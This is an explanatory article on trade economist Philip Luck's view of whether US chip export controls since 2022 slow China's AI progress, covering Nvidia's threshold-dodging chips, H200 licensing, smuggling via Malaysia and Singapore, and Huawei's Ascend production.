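# Philip Luck on whether chip export controls are slowing China's AI progress

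## Who is Philip Luck, and what did the 2022–2024 chip controls restrict?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and of the machines that make those processors. These restrictions are export controls, which forbid the sale of a listed product to certain buyers or countries, or require a government licence for it. Economists, officials and chip companies disagree about whether the controls are slowing China's AI progress. Philip Luck, a trade economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, says targeted controls "remain essential". He also argues that the US has hastened China's move away from US technology by applying the controls too broadly, mostly without allies, and by recently using them as a bargaining tool.

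Both claims can be true at once, but neither is an estimate of how far the controls have set China back. Luck has not given one in his main writing on the subject.

### Luck's career and his texts

Philip Luck is a trade economist. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Davis, and taught at Drexel University, Claremont McKenna College and the University of Colorado Denver while researching how trade and migration reshape firms, supply chains and labour markets. From 2022 to 2025 he was deputy chief economist at the State Department, where, according to his website, he led analysis of sanctions and export-control evasion.

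Luck served in the administration that wrote the chip rules, but not in the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls and drafted these rules. Neither his website nor his CSIS biography mentions a role in drafting them. When CSIS (2025) appointed him director of its Economics Program in January 2025, it named the drivers of US technology competitiveness as one of his research priorities.

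Luck gives his view in two texts from April 2026. The broader one is *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a CSIS essay he wrote with Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy and Ilaria Mazzocco on how Washington and Beijing came to use export controls against each other. The four write that targeted controls "remain essential", but the example they give next is Iran's weapons industry, so the phrase is weaker support for the chip controls than it seems when quoted alone.

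The other text, CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, reports a survey of US technology exporters, which Luck and Koren ran between January and March 2026. Thirty-one respondents gave substantive answers, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry. Three trade associations distributed the questionnaire, and Koren and Luck warn that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. They assume controls are needed and measure what slow licensing costs American sellers.

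The two texts cover little of the evidence that dominates the public argument. Neither discusses DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models drew wide attention in January 2025, or the smuggling of AI chips. The second omission is a little surprising given Luck's State Department work on evasion. The texts mention the Ascend, Huawei's rival to Nvidia's AI chips, only once, when noting that a US clarification of the rules around it preceded a Chinese halt to rare-earth exports in May 2025.

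Of Luck's other publications, the closest to this subject is a May 2026 brief on tariffs and AI data centres, written with Evan Brown, Michael Gary and Koren and listed on the page of CSIS's *Economics Program and Scholl Chair in International Business*. It covers the American side of the AI competition with China. His press comments between August and October 2026 were mostly about sanctions on Russia and Iran and the US trade war with Canada.

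### Why AI depends on compute

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer feeds text through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the numbers so that the next predictions are slightly better, repeating this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. No single chip could finish it in a useful time, so developers spread it over thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of arithmetic. Running the finished model takes further calculation for every question a user asks. "Compute" is the usual word for the total calculating capacity available, which depends on both the number and the quality of the chips.

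Quality here includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. A fast processor sits idle if its memory cannot supply data quickly enough. Chips training one model together must keep exchanging results, so a slow link between them holds up the whole group. The US rules have limited all three at one time or another.

In Senate testimony in June 2026, Feith (2026), who supports the controls, called compute probably the decisive factor in the contest between the United States and China. He argued that China already has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a government willing to spend, but that its best AI chips are much less capable than America's. Compute is also the easiest input to control, because advanced chips are physical objects that very few factories can make, while ideas and software can be copied freely across borders.

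### October 2022: chips, tools and people

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) released rules that required a licence to send China advanced AI chips or computers containing them. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban in practice. The rules also covered chipmaking equipment, because China would not need to import advanced chips if it could make them itself. US citizens and companies also needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese plants, even if they could not tell what the chips were for.

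The equipment controls took effect the day BIS announced them, the limits on people five days later and the chip controls on 21 October. Companies complained about the lack of notice. BIS answered a year later that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

An ordinary export control would have missed most of the restricted chips because they aren't shipped from the United States. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American tools, so the rule applies very widely. Luck and his co-authors recount that BIS even asserted authority over Dutch machines for lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon,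 until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

The 2022 package added two new versions of this rule, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers. It also widened an existing version for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that cannot receive US goods without a licence. BIS had listed four of the 28 over supercomputers that it believed had a role in nuclear explosive work.

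The list then grew quickly. Luck and his co-authors count an average of 10 Chinese companies added per year from 2014 to 2018 and 50 per year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of the later additions were companies that had helped Russia get around export controls, so the totals are a poor measure of how much the chip controls tightened.

### How Nvidia designed around the thresholds

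The 2022 rule restricted a chip as advanced only if it met two thresholds. The first was a link to other chips with a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, according to the law firm Covington (2022). The second was an arithmetic score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A chip can typically do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts both on one scale. BIS later named the score "total processing performance".

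Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score was therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold, and its link ran at exactly 600 GB/s, so it needed a licence. Nvidia responded with the A800, the same chip with the link cut to 400 GB/s. The A800 still scored 4,992 but no longer met the link condition, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

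The H800 was a version of the newer H100 with its link slowed in the same way. For several months in 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy it, although its arithmetic score was about three times that of the A100, which Washington had banned the previous October. The slower link did hamper large training runs, but apparently only modestly. BIS concluded that the downgraded chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", a judgement Allen and Goldston quote in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*.

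The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023 with a second round of controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its China chips around the link test, which BIS now dropped. BIS replaced it with "performance density", the arithmetic score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that without a density test, a buyer could match one restricted chip by combining several smaller ones.

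Any chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, whatever its link speed. Below that, the trade publication Export Compliance Daily lists a sliding scale:

- A score from 2,400 up to 4,800 triggered the control at a density of 1.6 or more.
- A score of 1,600 or more triggered it at a density of 3.2 or more.

The A800 was just over the 4,800 threshold and the H800 far over it, so both now needed a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, did not. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. It measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2.

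| Nvidia chip | Arithmetic score | Link (GB/s) | Density | Controlled under 2022 test? | Controlled under 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

To comply with the 2023 rule, Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic score to roughly 15 percent of the H100's, a far deeper cut than it had made for the A800 or H800. But the rule no longer limited the speed of the link between chips, so Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s. The thresholds didn't limit memory either, and the H20 has more of it than the original H100. Running a finished model usually strains memory more than arithmetic, so the H20 was considerably better for that purpose than its score suggests.

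In 2023, BIS also extended the licence requirement to several groups of other countries. Most applicants there could expect approval, but local subsidiaries of Chinese companies could not.

Washington has since changed course more than once. The Trump administration signalled in July 2025 that it would license the H20 as part of a trade truce, Fortune (2025) reported, and in January 2026 it moved some advanced chips to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls by barring Chinese AI firms from using advanced US chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the step in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

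### December 2024: memory

By 2024 imports were only part of the problem for Washington, because Chinese companies were also designing their own AI chips. Huawei had put an advanced Chinese-made processor in a phone in 2023. But an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that a very wide connection can supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Almost all of the world's HBM came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

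The December 2024 round restricted sales of HBM to China and tightened the limits on chipmaking tools. BIS added 140 organisations, including some from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, to the Entity List over the risk that they would divert goods to forbidden buyers. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, which is not Luck's work, adds that countries such as Japan and the Netherlands could earn exemptions by adopting similar rules. The memory control applied to HBM sold separately, so the H20, which came with its memory attached, stayed legal for the time being.

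### What the controls were for

The official aim was military. BIS wrote in 2022 that it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons development, intelligence and surveillance. In 2023 it wrote that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve weapon design. It also described its approach as "calibrated" and said it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade.

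Other statements from the same administration went further. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Harithas and Schumacher treat this line as central in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Luck and his co-authors also read the policy in this wider sense, writing that the Biden administration saw export controls as an underused tool "to slow China's development of advanced AI".

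The two aims need different tests. Sullivan's standard is about keeping a lead, so the controls could meet it even if Chinese AI improved every year, as long as American AI improved faster. The military aim is harder to check from outside. It depends on what the Chinese armed forces can do with the compute they get, which may be much less than a leading AI company needs.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it wrote the rules, told The Wire China that he and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo believed "there's a time limit on how good these controls are going to be". He said China would spend heavily to get around them.

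## Does Luck think the controls speed up China's own technology?

Yes. In the April 2026 essay for CSIS, Luck and his co-authors argue that US export controls, tariffs and investment barriers have together sped up China's replacement of foreign technology with its own products. They don't separate out the effect of the 2022–2024 chip rules.

### How lost access could speed up substitution

Few people dispute that Beijing wanted to rely less on American technology long before October 2022. The argument is that this policy goal did not bring Chinese suppliers customers. As long as Chinese chip factories could buy better American machines, they had little reason to use worse local ones, so local toolmakers missed the sales and feedback they needed to improve.

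The controls changed that calculation by removing some American products from the market and making others look likely to follow. Substitutes that would have struggled to find buyers became worth funding, and companies that had ignored Beijing's appeals to buy Chinese now had a commercial reason to do so. Luck and his co-authors write that Chinese companies and research organisations began investing in substitutes "at an unprecedented pace", and that the controls "helped align" Chinese organisations that had been less committed to the national goal.

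One piece of evidence is the surge in Chinese additions to the Entity List in 2023 and 2024. The Pentagon and the Treasury keep separate lists with more than 100 Chinese companies each. A listed company needs new suppliers, and other companies may look for them too in case they are listed next. But the length of these lists is a measure of US government action, so it is only weak evidence of how China responded.

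The essay's better evidence comes from 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales to China of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out and check a chip's circuits. The administration imposed the restriction during a fight over tariffs and rare earths, and lifted it a few weeks later as part of a truce. By then Beijing had redirected funding to Chinese EDA companies, and Luck and his co-authors say its urgency did not fade when the American software came back.

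If that account is right, the EDA ban left American companies with better-funded rivals. The four authors give no figures for the funding before or after, so it is unclear how much it grew. The ban is also an awkward comparison for the chip controls, because it provoked China nearly as much as a lasting ban would have but ended too soon to deny it much. The chip controls have now lasted four years and do keep important products out of China.

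### Credibility with allies

The essay's second argument concerns the effects of trading controls away. Luck and his co-authors write that until 2025 the US had never treated export controls as bargaining chips, and changed them only when the threat or the technology changed. That September, after the summer truce, the US extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China responded with a sweeping licensing regime for rare earths, and within weeks both governments had suspended their new rules for a year.

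An ally that sees this has reason to doubt that the controls were ever about security. It may also fear bearing the cost of a joint control that Washington then drops for a trade concession. Allied cooperation matters because a control that only one country applies is easy to defeat. If a Japanese or Dutch company sells an equivalent machine, the American company loses the sale and China loses very little. The argument seems sound to the extent that allies think this way, but the essay names no government that has refused to cooperate for this reason.

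Luck and his co-authors propose fewer controls, tied to national security and agreed by small groups of allies. The existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has coordinated controls on goods with both civilian and military uses since 1996. It works by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block any proposal, and a new control takes about three years. In 2024 the US and its allies began agreeing on some controls without Russia. Luck and his co-authors want to build on that with flexible coalitions that can act quickly.

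They also recommend an economic analysis of costs and benefits, and talks with Beijing about common rules for adding companies to lists, removing them and checking who really uses a product. They do not say which existing controls on AI chips this approach would keep, so someone could accept every recommendation and still defend or oppose the ban on the H100.

In April 2026 the authors wrote in the essay that Washington had in effect paused new controls affecting China since the October 2025 trade talks. The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips has since ended that pause. CSIS experts discuss the rule in Kurland (2026), *New Export Controls on Remote Access*.

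### What the exporter survey measures

Luck's other text is about American sellers. BIS has 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the president, and in 2023 it took 38 days on average. In Koren and Luck's CSIS survey, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 33 percent reported more than 300. Only 22 percent said their reviews usually finished within the legal limit. Koren and Luck point out that the comparison with the 2023 average is loose because their respondents sell mostly semiconductor products.

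Fifty-four percent of the firms said they had lost business because of the delays, and 58 percent had lost customers to foreign competitors. Of the survey's findings, these come closest to supporting the substitution argument. But respondents named competitors in the European Union, Japan and South Korea as well as in China, and a customer who moves from an American supplier to a Japanese one does not make China more self-reliant.

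Firms that listed China as a main export market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for other firms. Several respondents said that applications for China waited at the final stage while BIS leaders decided on policy. But the two groups had only 20 and seven firms, and each firm gave an average for all its licences. Koren and Luck did not ask respondents to compare applications for China with other applications, and they note that sales to China may raise harder security questions.

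The share of firms with more than $10 million of exports held up is 76 percent in the survey report and 42 percent in the essay. The figures probably differ because the report counts only firms that disclosed a sum, and about a third of those asked declined. Koren and Luck do not publish the raw counts, but 13 firms would fit both figures, since 13 is 76 percent of 17 and 42 percent of the full sample of 31. It is safer to quote 42 percent as a minimum for the whole sample, because some of the firms that declined may also have had more than $10 million held up.

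The sample is too limited to support fine distinctions. Forty-one people opened the questionnaire, but 10 left before the first real section, so each of the remaining 31 accounts for about three percentage points. The sample also probably tilts towards firms with bad experiences, 94 percent of respondents work for companies with more than 500 employees, and nobody could verify what they reported. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business with China, heard similar complaints in July 2026 in a separate survey that also happened to have 31 respondents.

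The CSIS survey measures licensing delays but not Chinese AI progress. A slow licence could hold China back for a while by delaying the goods, yet eventually lead the customer to switch to another supplier.

### Would China have done it anyway?

Anyone who claims that the controls sped up Chinese technology is comparing today's China with a China that never faced them. The controls help Chinese suppliers by bringing them money and customers, but also hurt them by cutting them off from foreign parts, machines and advice. Luck and his co-authors describe the first effect but say little about the second.

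Gregory Allen, a CSIS scholar of AI policy, examined both for companies that make chipmaking equipment, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. He traces the goal of self-sufficiency in semiconductors to a Chinese science plan of 2006. A 2015 roadmap called for Chinese toolmakers to supply 30 percent of the equipment for fairly advanced chips (the 20–14 nanometre generations) before 2025, and for China to build the most advanced kind of lithography machine before 2030. These plans came before April 2018, when Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and, in Allen's telling, opened the modern era of chip controls.

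State money followed the targets, including a large investment by a state fund in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015. Allen also cites $1.3 billion in state support for its rival Naura in 2021. That support came before the October 2022 rules but after the ZTE ban and Washington's restrictions on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, so it cannot show what Beijing would have spent without controls.

Allen's best evidence is a series on research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers. Spending had grown explosively since 2015, and its growth slowed somewhat after 2021 but stayed high. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. Allen suggests that Chinese enthusiasm was already close to its maximum by 2022, while the new rules made foreign help harder to get. Another explanation he offers is that Chinese factories rushed to stockpile foreign machines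 before the next round of controls, and so temporarily bought fewer local ones. He concedes that he cannot tell from his data which explanation is right. The data also leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be among the most important.

These companies started small. In 2023 they supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment that chipmakers in China bought, or about 15 percent by another estimate, nearly all of it for older kinds of chips. Allen adds that China came to dominate solar panels and built a formidable electric-car industry without American export controls spurring it on. Those examples are a good reason not to assume that controls explain Chinese success, although solar cells are far easier to make than advanced chips.

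Yet Allen's paper also contains perhaps the best example for Luck's side. In 2019 the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant US control applied to YMTC then, but the company had seen what happened to ZTE and feared being next. This is very close to the alignment that Luck and his co-authors describe. Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese companies and officials want independence more, but he denies that this means they will achieve it sooner.

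The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Luck's essay is persuasive about effort but offers almost no evidence on results. Allen has data on results, but they cover only equipment and end in 2023 and 2024. Wessner (2026) argued in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's technological progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that Washington should pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation at home. This is compatible with most of what Allen found, because a Chinese toolmaker can lose several years to the controls and still catch up later. Allen's figures cover too short a period to rule that out.

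Other CSIS papers disagree about which controls backfire. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says broad American limits on equipment "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to drop US toolmakers. *The End of Export Controls* says the equipment limits agreed with Japan and the Netherlands set China back years, but that the limits on chips sped up its industry. Both could be right about equipment, since a Chinese factory can replace its American suppliers and still end up years behind. The second paper's view is also plausible because a ban on foreign AI chips leaves Chinese designers with less competition at home, while a joint ban on tools limits how many chips they can make.

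### What happened when Washington reopened sales

If lost access drives substitution, restoring access might be expected to slow it. The US has now tried this twice.

The first attempt was the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China. Washington began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, then agreed in the summer truce to let sales resume. But China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the chip. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold very few.

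The H200 was a much bigger concession. It matches the H100 in arithmetic, scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the BIS measure, and has more memory than either. President Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began considering applications case by case. American officials seem to have been keen to approve them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to move faster. The China applications in Luck's survey, by contrast, had stalled, though much of the pressure probably came after the survey closed.

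By the end of May 2026, BIS had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as approved but not shipped. In mid-July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

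By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. That summer, officials told Chinese companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000, but should prefer Chinese chips for running models. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries arrived in August under individual import licences. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese companies can still train models in data centres abroad, so this condition did more to protect the market for Chinese chips than to deprive Chinese developers of compute.

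Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Kress gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

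That sum is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it comes to only $4,000 per chip. An eight-chip H200 server was selling in China for more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $115,000 per chip. Even a year earlier, before the shortage tripled prices, a chip would have sold for nearly $40,000. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. In both cases, far fewer H200s reached the mainland than Washington was willing to allow.

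Luck can cite this as a larger repeat of the EDA case, since Washington again restored access and Beijing again carried on with substitution. But Allen had predicted much the same thing, writing that no change in US policy would persuade China to give up its effort to replace American chipmaking equipment, so Beijing's refusal in 2026 does little to show which of them is right. The contrast with the years before 2022 is better evidence, because China already had its self-sufficiency targets then and still let its companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely. The controls are the obvious candidate for what changed Beijing's mind about those imports. But China also had more of its own AI chips to protect by 2026, which makes the comparison less clear.

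The episode gives less support to the claim that the controls aligned Chinese companies with the national goal, because the internet companies still want Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne adds that buyers were turning to intermediaries, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that needs no special permission from Washington, worth over $35 billion at list price. Beijing would not have to hold back import approvals if these companies had come to prefer Chinese chips. The controls probably did more to align chipmakers such as YMTC, which depend on foreign machines that Washington could cut off, than to align the companies that train AI models.

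It also weakens the common argument that selling chips to China would hold back China's own industry. In EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), Emily Harding of CSIS says some policymakers now feel misled by that argument. She complains that Chinese companies obtained leading technology and copied it. A simpler problem, in the case of the H200, is that Beijing can refuse the chips. Luck's essay doesn't commit him to the argument for selling, since he and his co-authors say the urgency outlasts the control that caused it.

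For most of 2026, Beijing's import limits kept more H200s out of mainland China than Washington's licensing did. If a shortage of those chips slowed Chinese developers during that time, much of the delay was Beijing's choice. The US controls were responsible for that part only to the extent that they led Beijing to avoid relying on American supply.

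## How much do smuggling and Huawei's chips weaken the controls?

Smuggling and Huawei's chips weaken the controls considerably, but probably not enough to end China's shortage of compute. Apart from the licensed H200s, Chinese companies have obtained banned Nvidia chips through smugglers, rented them in foreign data centres and bought AI chips from Huawei. Gregory Allen argued in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025) that the controls could work only if Washington prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia.

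Luck gives no figures for smuggling or Huawei's chips in his two texts of April 2026. His assessment still depends on both, because controls that keep few chips out of China have the drawbacks he describes but little benefit.

### Smuggled chips

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started only when legal supplies dried up. Allen found no public evidence of it before October 2023, while Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800. By early 2024, his industry sources were describing large operations to smuggle H100s. That summer The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, and each network gave evidence of sales to China worth more than $100 million. At $40,000 per chip, $800 million would buy about 20,000 chips. This estimate is rough, because some of the money would have paid for servers and other networks presumably didn't talk to reporters.

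The Center for a New American Security, another Washington research organisation, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that the median deserves little weight on its own, but it gives a sense of scale. Even if all 140,000 were H100s, there would be fewer than the 200,000 that Allen reports in Colossus, the American company xAI's computing cluster, in early 2025.

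Smuggled chips usually reach China through a third country. Nvidia sells chips to a server manufacturer, which sells servers to a data-centre company in South-East Asia, and someone later ships them to China. The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced banned chips reportedly found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, but said it did not know how they had reached Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. With the usual eight chips in each, they would hold about 7,300. That is few compared with what a leading company needs, but could be plenty for a military laboratory.

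Inspections can miss smuggled servers because smugglers have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines for inspectors to find.

Nvidia's accounts are weaker evidence of smuggling. Singapore was the billing address for 18 percent of the company's revenue in the financial year before Allen's report, but the shipping address for only 2 percent. The gap may be innocent, because many multinational companies pay through Singapore for goods they use elsewhere.

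### Chips bought or rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use a banned chip outside China, for example by buying it through a foreign subsidiary. Such purchases have required a licence since November 2023, but the Trump administration left some doubt about that requirement in 2025 when it dropped a broader Biden-era licensing plan. As Wise, of the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains, BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that the requirement covers companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

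One gap in the controls is that they do not stop Chinese companies from buying AI chips in the United States, as Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). His example is Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres was a main supplier to Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the current scandal over Nvidia's chips.

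Megaspeed rented out computing power, a business that had no comparable limit until November 2026. A company based in Singapore could buy chips without a licence, install them in Malaysia and sell time on them to Chinese developers over the internet. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, but it had a commitment from the Chinese internet company Alibaba and later raised billions of dollars. It has since bought more than 136,000 Nvidia processors for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

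That figure is for purchases, and nobody has shown how many of the chips went to China. The location may hardly matter to Alibaba's engineers, who can train a model on a chip in Malaysia about as well as on one in Shanghai. But it matters a good deal to the US government, which has some hope of cutting off access to rented chips and almost no hope of recovering smuggled ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is Washington's attempt to do this. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. BIS decides applications case by case and exempts systems that recommend products or posts on shopping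 sites and social media.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the BIS arithmetic score, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones that work as a unit. A Chinese developer can apparently still rent smaller amounts from unconnected centres, but would struggle to train one large model across them.

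Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Chinese companies made their progress up to early December 2026 largely without this restriction.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies. BIS says it may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them. Luck and his co-authors would rather have small coalitions of allies agree on controls. The smuggling cases support their argument for cooperation, since investigators in Malaysia and Singapore can reach warehouses and suspects that BIS can't easily reach. Threats may win some of that help, but probably not the shared commitment Luck wants.

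### What the December hearing put on record

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He had long denied this, and it was the first time he had acknowledged it publicly, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Huang did not say how many chips had been diverted, and his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), contains no quantities either. McGuire considers that count the most important thing the week's hearings could have produced, and writes that Huang "could not, or would not," supply one.

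The firmest numbers come from trade records. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that five months later, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia, worth about $787 million. Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low.

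McGuire has counted Nvidia's best chip as about four H100s. If that ratio holds for the GB300, that month's imports equaled about 70,000 H100s, or roughly a quarter to a third of Huawei's total 2025 output by the estimates below. A single intermediary can therefore matter a great deal, although these records, too, show chips reaching Malaysia rather than China.

Senator Elizabeth Warren gave a much larger figure at the hearing, saying that Nvidia had sold "nearly a million advanced chips to China", according to an unofficial transcript, Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). She did not explain the number, and it isn't a count of smuggled chips, since many of the sales may have been legal.

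Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that Huang told the senators he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He thought the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia's customers had built the chips into computers. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

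### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips

Huawei doesn't need to smuggle chips that Chinese factories can make. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. "7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips, not an exact measurement of any part. The processor was a surprise because SMIC made it without the machines that leading factories now use for such chips.

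A chip factory prints circuits by coating a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shining light through a patterned mask and etching the pattern into the layer beneath. Finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never delivered one to China. SMIC relies on older deep ultraviolet machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

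One exposure on those machines can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart, and parts of a 7-nanometre chip need half that spacing or less. SMIC therefore prints and etches every other line, then coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Two passes at 80 nanometres give lines 40 nanometres apart, and further passes can bring them closer. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in a similar way before it switched to EUV, so engineers already knew the method worked.

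The extra passes slow production, because each one occupies a machine that could be printing another wafer. They also lower the yield, the share of chips that work well enough to sell. Each pass must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres and adds steps in which a speck of dust can ruin a circuit.

Larger chips are more likely to contain a flaw. The processor in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip has about six times the area of the phone processor. If flaws occur at random and only 20 percent of the AI processors have none, then about 76 percent of the phone processors would have none at the same rate of flaws. This helps explain why Huawei can make more than 50 million phone chips a year but struggles to make hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

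### How many Ascend chips are really Chinese

Allen estimated in March 2025 that an SMIC wafer held about 80 Ascend dies, the individual pieces of silicon that go into finished chips, and that about 20 percent of them were fully functional. Each wafer therefore produced about 16 good dies. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies, so 16 dies are enough for eight chips. If a quarter of those chips failed during assembly, six would be left.

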